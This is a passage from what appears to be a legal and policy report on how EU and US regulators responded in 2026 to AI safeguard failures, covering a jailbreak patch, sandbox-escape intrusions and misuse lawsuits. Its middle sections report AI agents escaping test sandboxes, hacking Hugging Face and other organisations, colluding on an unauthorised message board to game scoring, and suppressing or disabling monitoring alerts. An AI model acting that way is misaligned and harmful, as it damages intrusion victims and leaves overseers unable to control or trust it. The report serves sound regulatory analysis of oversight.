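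Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly.

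The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work done in that period as ensuring that Fable was aligned with US interests. It is unclear how much the classifier mattered compared with Anthropic's promises, especially if federal testers already considered the old safeguards strong. The 18 days also included negotiations, so they are a poor measure of how long the patch took.

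The government would not leave the model available to foreign nationals while Anthropic monitored for misuse and prepared a fix, even though Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. The fix was reactive, since Anthropic made it after someone had defeated the safeguards, but it was a stronger live filter.

To keep Fable off the EU market by an urgent order, the Commission would have needed different grounds, namely a prima facie finding that Anthropic had infringed the AI Act. A narrow jailbreak that revealed no capability that other models lacked would have been weak evidence of an infringement.

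Under the Code, Anthropic could have deployed the new classifier without assessing it first, because it strengthened the safeguards. But the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so Anthropic plans to refine it. If a later version let through enough dangerous requests to undermine the case for release, Anthropic would have to complete a full assessment before deploying that version.

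## How regulators have acted when safeguards failed

Most of the enforcement in 2026 followed incidents in which AI companies lost control of their own models during testing. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed similar intrusions later that month. Neither case involved a customer misusing a released product, so the incidents are only indirectly relevant to account bans and jailbreak patches. But they led regulators to ask how companies monitor their models, and OpenAI has defended itself largely by citing the fixes it made afterwards.

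### The July 2026 intrusions

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 and on a more capable model it had not yet released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

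METR, the AI testing organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That is a poor result, because OpenAI had access to its own agents' records, without the privacy limits and missing logs that can hide what a customer is doing. The delay doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI's abuse team would catch a customer, though, because that team watches a different kind of traffic.

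OpenAI responded by moving tests into more isolated environments, tightening controls on agents and spending more on intervening quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. But in early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company that plans to rely more on monitoring as its models improve would have to address both findings in its case for release.

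Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

### The Commission's information requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying the incidents showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers". The official was speaking on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Another official said the Commission would consider following up more formally.

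The EU sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's date of 24 August is more likely to be right than Mondaq's 29 August, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

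The other set concerned safety and security, and covered three topics:

- security, including how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- the access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI regulation, describes the questions about theft and recommendations. The question about recommendations could matter a great deal to a company that relies on detection. If outside testers warned the company in March that its log review misses people who spread a project over several accounts, the Commission can ask what it had done about the warning by August. If the company had done nothing, it would find it hard to argue that its monitoring is adequate.

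#### Whether the first requests were about the incidents

Accounts differ on why the Commission sent the August requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, and the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents insufficient.

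ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described a different sequence to journalists in Lisbon in November. She said the first requests had asked the largest companies about their use of outside testers and their monitoring after release. The companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents.

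Virkkunen's version is more convincing. She is responsible for this policy area, and she had given a similar account on 9 October, before Euronews published its story, saying that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. However, Constantin also reports that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The July hacks very probably influenced that question, so the August requests seem to have been partly a response to the incidents, although they were general in form.

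#### What the Commission asked in November

The November questions covered the number of incidents, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as they should, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

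This complaint is relevant to any developer whose case for release depends on detection. If officials read about an incident in a newspaper before the developer notices it, they have a reason to doubt the developer's other detection figures. They would have the same reason if police or victims kept finding abusive accounts that the developer had missed.

Virkkunen added that information requests are always the first step and that the Commission can also open investigations. The requests therefore show which subjects interest the AI Office, but not which answers it would accept. The AI Office has not published a minimum detection rate or a maximum time for banning an abusive account.

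#### The scientific panel

The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise on the AI Act. They include specialists in misuse, cyberattacks and model evaluation. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on recent losses of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

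Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. The panel's October meeting cannot have prompted the first requests, which went out more than six weeks earlier, but it may have influenced the November questions, which followed four weeks later. The Commission describes the meeting as a discussion and does not mention a formal alert.

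#### Virkkunen's comment on dangerous models

Virkkunen has also favored prevention. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggests that companies' warnings about their own products may be partly marketing, but says a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also sees a clear risk that competition will push some companies to release products they have not tested enough.

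Her comment is stricter than the Code of Practice, which lets a signatory release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. She made the comment to the press, so it has no legal force. Still, if a company stresses its model's dangers in public but describes the same risks as well controlled in its Model Report, it should expect the AI Office to ask about the difference.

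### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The Commission may not have the power to act on the July incidents. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

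The official's position makes sense as policy, because a hospital suffers the same damage whether the model that attacks it is on sale or still in testing, but the legal text supports it less clearly. The exclusion ends when the provider places the model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into a company's server affects that company, but nobody has supplied the company with a model.

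The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI, by contrast, meant to keep its agents in a closed environment.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models in the test was unreleased. The exclusion covers only work done before release, so it no longer protected further tests of GPT-5.6 if that model was already on the EU market in July. OpenAI could reply that it was testing an experimental version, and California's Attorney General describes the models as experimental. The Commission would then have to show that the version customers used and the version in the test were legally the same model.

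Article 55 gives the Commission another argument, because the duty to mitigate systemic risks covers risks that stem from development. Mentioning development would add little if the duty covered only events after release. A company's lawyers could answer that the word refers to dangers a provider creates during development that remain in the finished product, such as a flaw in the training data. Both readings are plausible. The companies' replies to the August requests don't settle the matter, since a company can reply without conceding that the regulator had the power to ask.

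A case about customers misusing a released model would raise none of these problems, because the provider would have placed the model on the market and Article 55 would clearly apply. Losing this argument would therefore reduce the Commission's power over laboratories' internal tests, but not its power over account enforcement and patching.

### Why California's AI law did not cover the intrusion

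Pho reported in September that state officials had decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains most of that decision, since nobody has reported a death or injury and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

The closest fit is the definition's fourth item, on models that deceive their developers. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because this test was about hacking. But an agent can break out of a sandbox through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to find that catastrophic risk had increased.

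Later reports come closer to meeting that definition. California has alleged that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI said in October that agents had suppressed alerts. If an agent did this during ordinary work and the behaviour materially raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it even if nobody was hurt.

### California v. OpenAI

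California acted under other laws despite SB 53's narrow definition. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the attack by early September. He already had some influence over OpenAI because he had approved its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report.

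At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into several incidents involving the company's models, as well as wider monitoring of whether the AI industry follows state law.

He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC and leaves room for 100 defendants whom the state has not yet identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

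#### The two claims

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

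Neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 in its account of the claims. The state could still rely on SB 53 in the first claim, most obviously on its rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other statutes. But the state doesn't need SB 53 to argue that OpenAI deceived the public, and if it leaves SB 53 out, it doesn't have to show that the statements concerned a catastrophe on the scale that law requires.

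#### What the state says about safeguards and monitoring

The complaint faults both OpenAI's preventive controls and its monitoring. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

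California alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists other alleged intrusions, including into government databases containing sensitive health information. The agents also allegedly gained administrator access to critical systems within OpenAI. If so, they may have been able to access the systems OpenAI used to monitor them, which would make any record of few alerts less reassuring.

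Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The number also shows that OpenAI detected, or later found, many of its failures, so a company that looked less carefully might have reported fewer. The state's more serious complaint is that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents.

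According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This may be the most practical warning in the case for a company that relies on reactive safeguards, because records of alerts, reviews and fixes help its defence only if it is prepared to produce them.

#### What the state wants from the court

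California is asking the court to change how OpenAI operates and to make it return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget, the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state thus treats both as safeguards OpenAI should have had before the tests, and does not suggest that either could replace the other.

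The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named companies would owe $400,000 between them, which is very little for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for example one per misleading statement. The orders and the claim on profits are still likely to matter more than the penalties.

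#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively to understand and correct the behaviour. He said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it has cooperated with the Attorney General and will continue to.

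The point about other laboratories helps OpenAI argue that the state is treating it unfairly, but may hurt it on foreseeability. If the whole industry knew before July that agents could escape from tests, OpenAI had reason to expect an escape too. The point would be safer to make if the other laboratories learned of the problem only because of the attack.

In the rest of the reply, OpenAI defends reactive safeguards by saying it investigated, disclosed what it found and repaired the weaknesses. This could persuade a judge that some of the orders California wants are no longer necessary. It would not answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading, because repairing the testing environment in August doesn't change whether OpenAI described it accurately in June.

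OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also written more broadly that society should build "resilience" so that it can withstand AI-driven disruption and recover quickly. They compared this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison supports keeping a useful technology available despite some accidents. It helps OpenAI less in this lawsuit, because the state objects to how OpenAI tested its models and isn't trying to stop people from using ChatGPT.

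### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

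About two weeks later, the agency sent both companies subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports, citing Axios, that the agency also planned to subpoena other organisations. These might include outside testers, whose records could show whether a company knew about a weakness before describing its safeguards to the public.

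The FTC doesn't need a special AI law to do this. If a company tells customers that it promptly detects and bans dangerous users, the agency can ask for the records that support the claim. It would be judging whether the company told the truth, as California's Attorney General would under SB 53, so a company that made modest claims would have less to defend. The agency can also treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, so it could challenge weak safeguards even if the company had described them accurately.

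### Cases about misuse by users

#### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest test of a fix made after misuse involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. At the end of 2025 and in early January 2026, users got Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, X said it had also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

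Regulators continued to act after these fixes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the new limits but continued the formal investigation it had opened on 12 January. Two days after X announced the limits, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing such images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU.

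Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok completely, then restored access within a few weeks, after X introduced or promised new safeguards. Later fixes were therefore enough for some governments to let the service resume, but investigators in Britain and the EU still wanted to know why the feature had launched without those safeguards. A developer in the same position should expect to explain the missing safeguards as well as show that its patch works.

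British and EU authorities were using online platform laws, which deal with illegal content, so their response may be of little help in predicting how the AI Office would judge other cases. One example is a provider that lets its model answer ambiguous cybersecurity questions and bans the people who abuse the answers. The AI Act's new ban has since set a stricter rule for sexualised images by requiring safeguards that both prevent and correct misuse.

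#### The shooting in British Columbia

The case most directly about account enforcement is British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province. British Columbia alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI said after the attack, in February 2026, that it had found and banned the shooter's account the previous June. It had considered telling the police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. It later discovered that the shooter had opened a second account.

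In this case the company detected the misuse and banned the account months before anyone died. The province objects to what the company did next. A ban blocks only one account and does not address the danger the person may pose in other ways, and it did not keep this user off ChatGPT.

British Columbia is suing as a government that was harmed, not as a regulator enforcing an AI law, so a judgment would not decide what the AI Act or SB 53 requires. But it could influence how developers write their enforcement rules. A company that bans people for planning violence must also decide when to warn the police. A threshold that is too high could expose the company to claims from victims, while one that is too low would send the police many reports about people who are only writing fiction or venting anger.

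#### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

At least eight US states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case. The states allege that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, the Associated Press reports. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit ahead of safety and released a product that facilitates violence, while falsely assuring users that it was safe.

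These suits concern a released product, but only some of the allegations involve misuse, such as asking the chatbot for help planning an attack. A lonely teenager who receives harmful advice is not misusing it, and banning the teenager's account would be a strange remedy. The states mainly criticise how OpenAI designed and described the product. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

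### Limits of the 2026 cases as precedents

None of these actions has produced a ruling on how well a developer must detect misuse, or how quickly it must ban an account or patch a jailbreak. The information requests are for gathering evidence, and the American complaints contain allegations that a company can still rebut, so neither is a finding that detection and patching are inadequate. The lack of an EU fine by early December does not amount to approval either, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months and was still reading the companies' answers.

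These cases also overrepresent failures, because regulators rarely announce that a company caught a criminal in time, and often nobody outside the company knows. So the public record probably makes regulators look more hostile to reactive safeguards than they are.

Regulators have asked what a company knew before an incident, what its monitoring should have shown, and whether its public claims matched its records. These questions are still useful to someone preparing a case for release. A developer can ask its own staff the same questions about its last ten serious misuse cases, including any it learned about from the police or the press.
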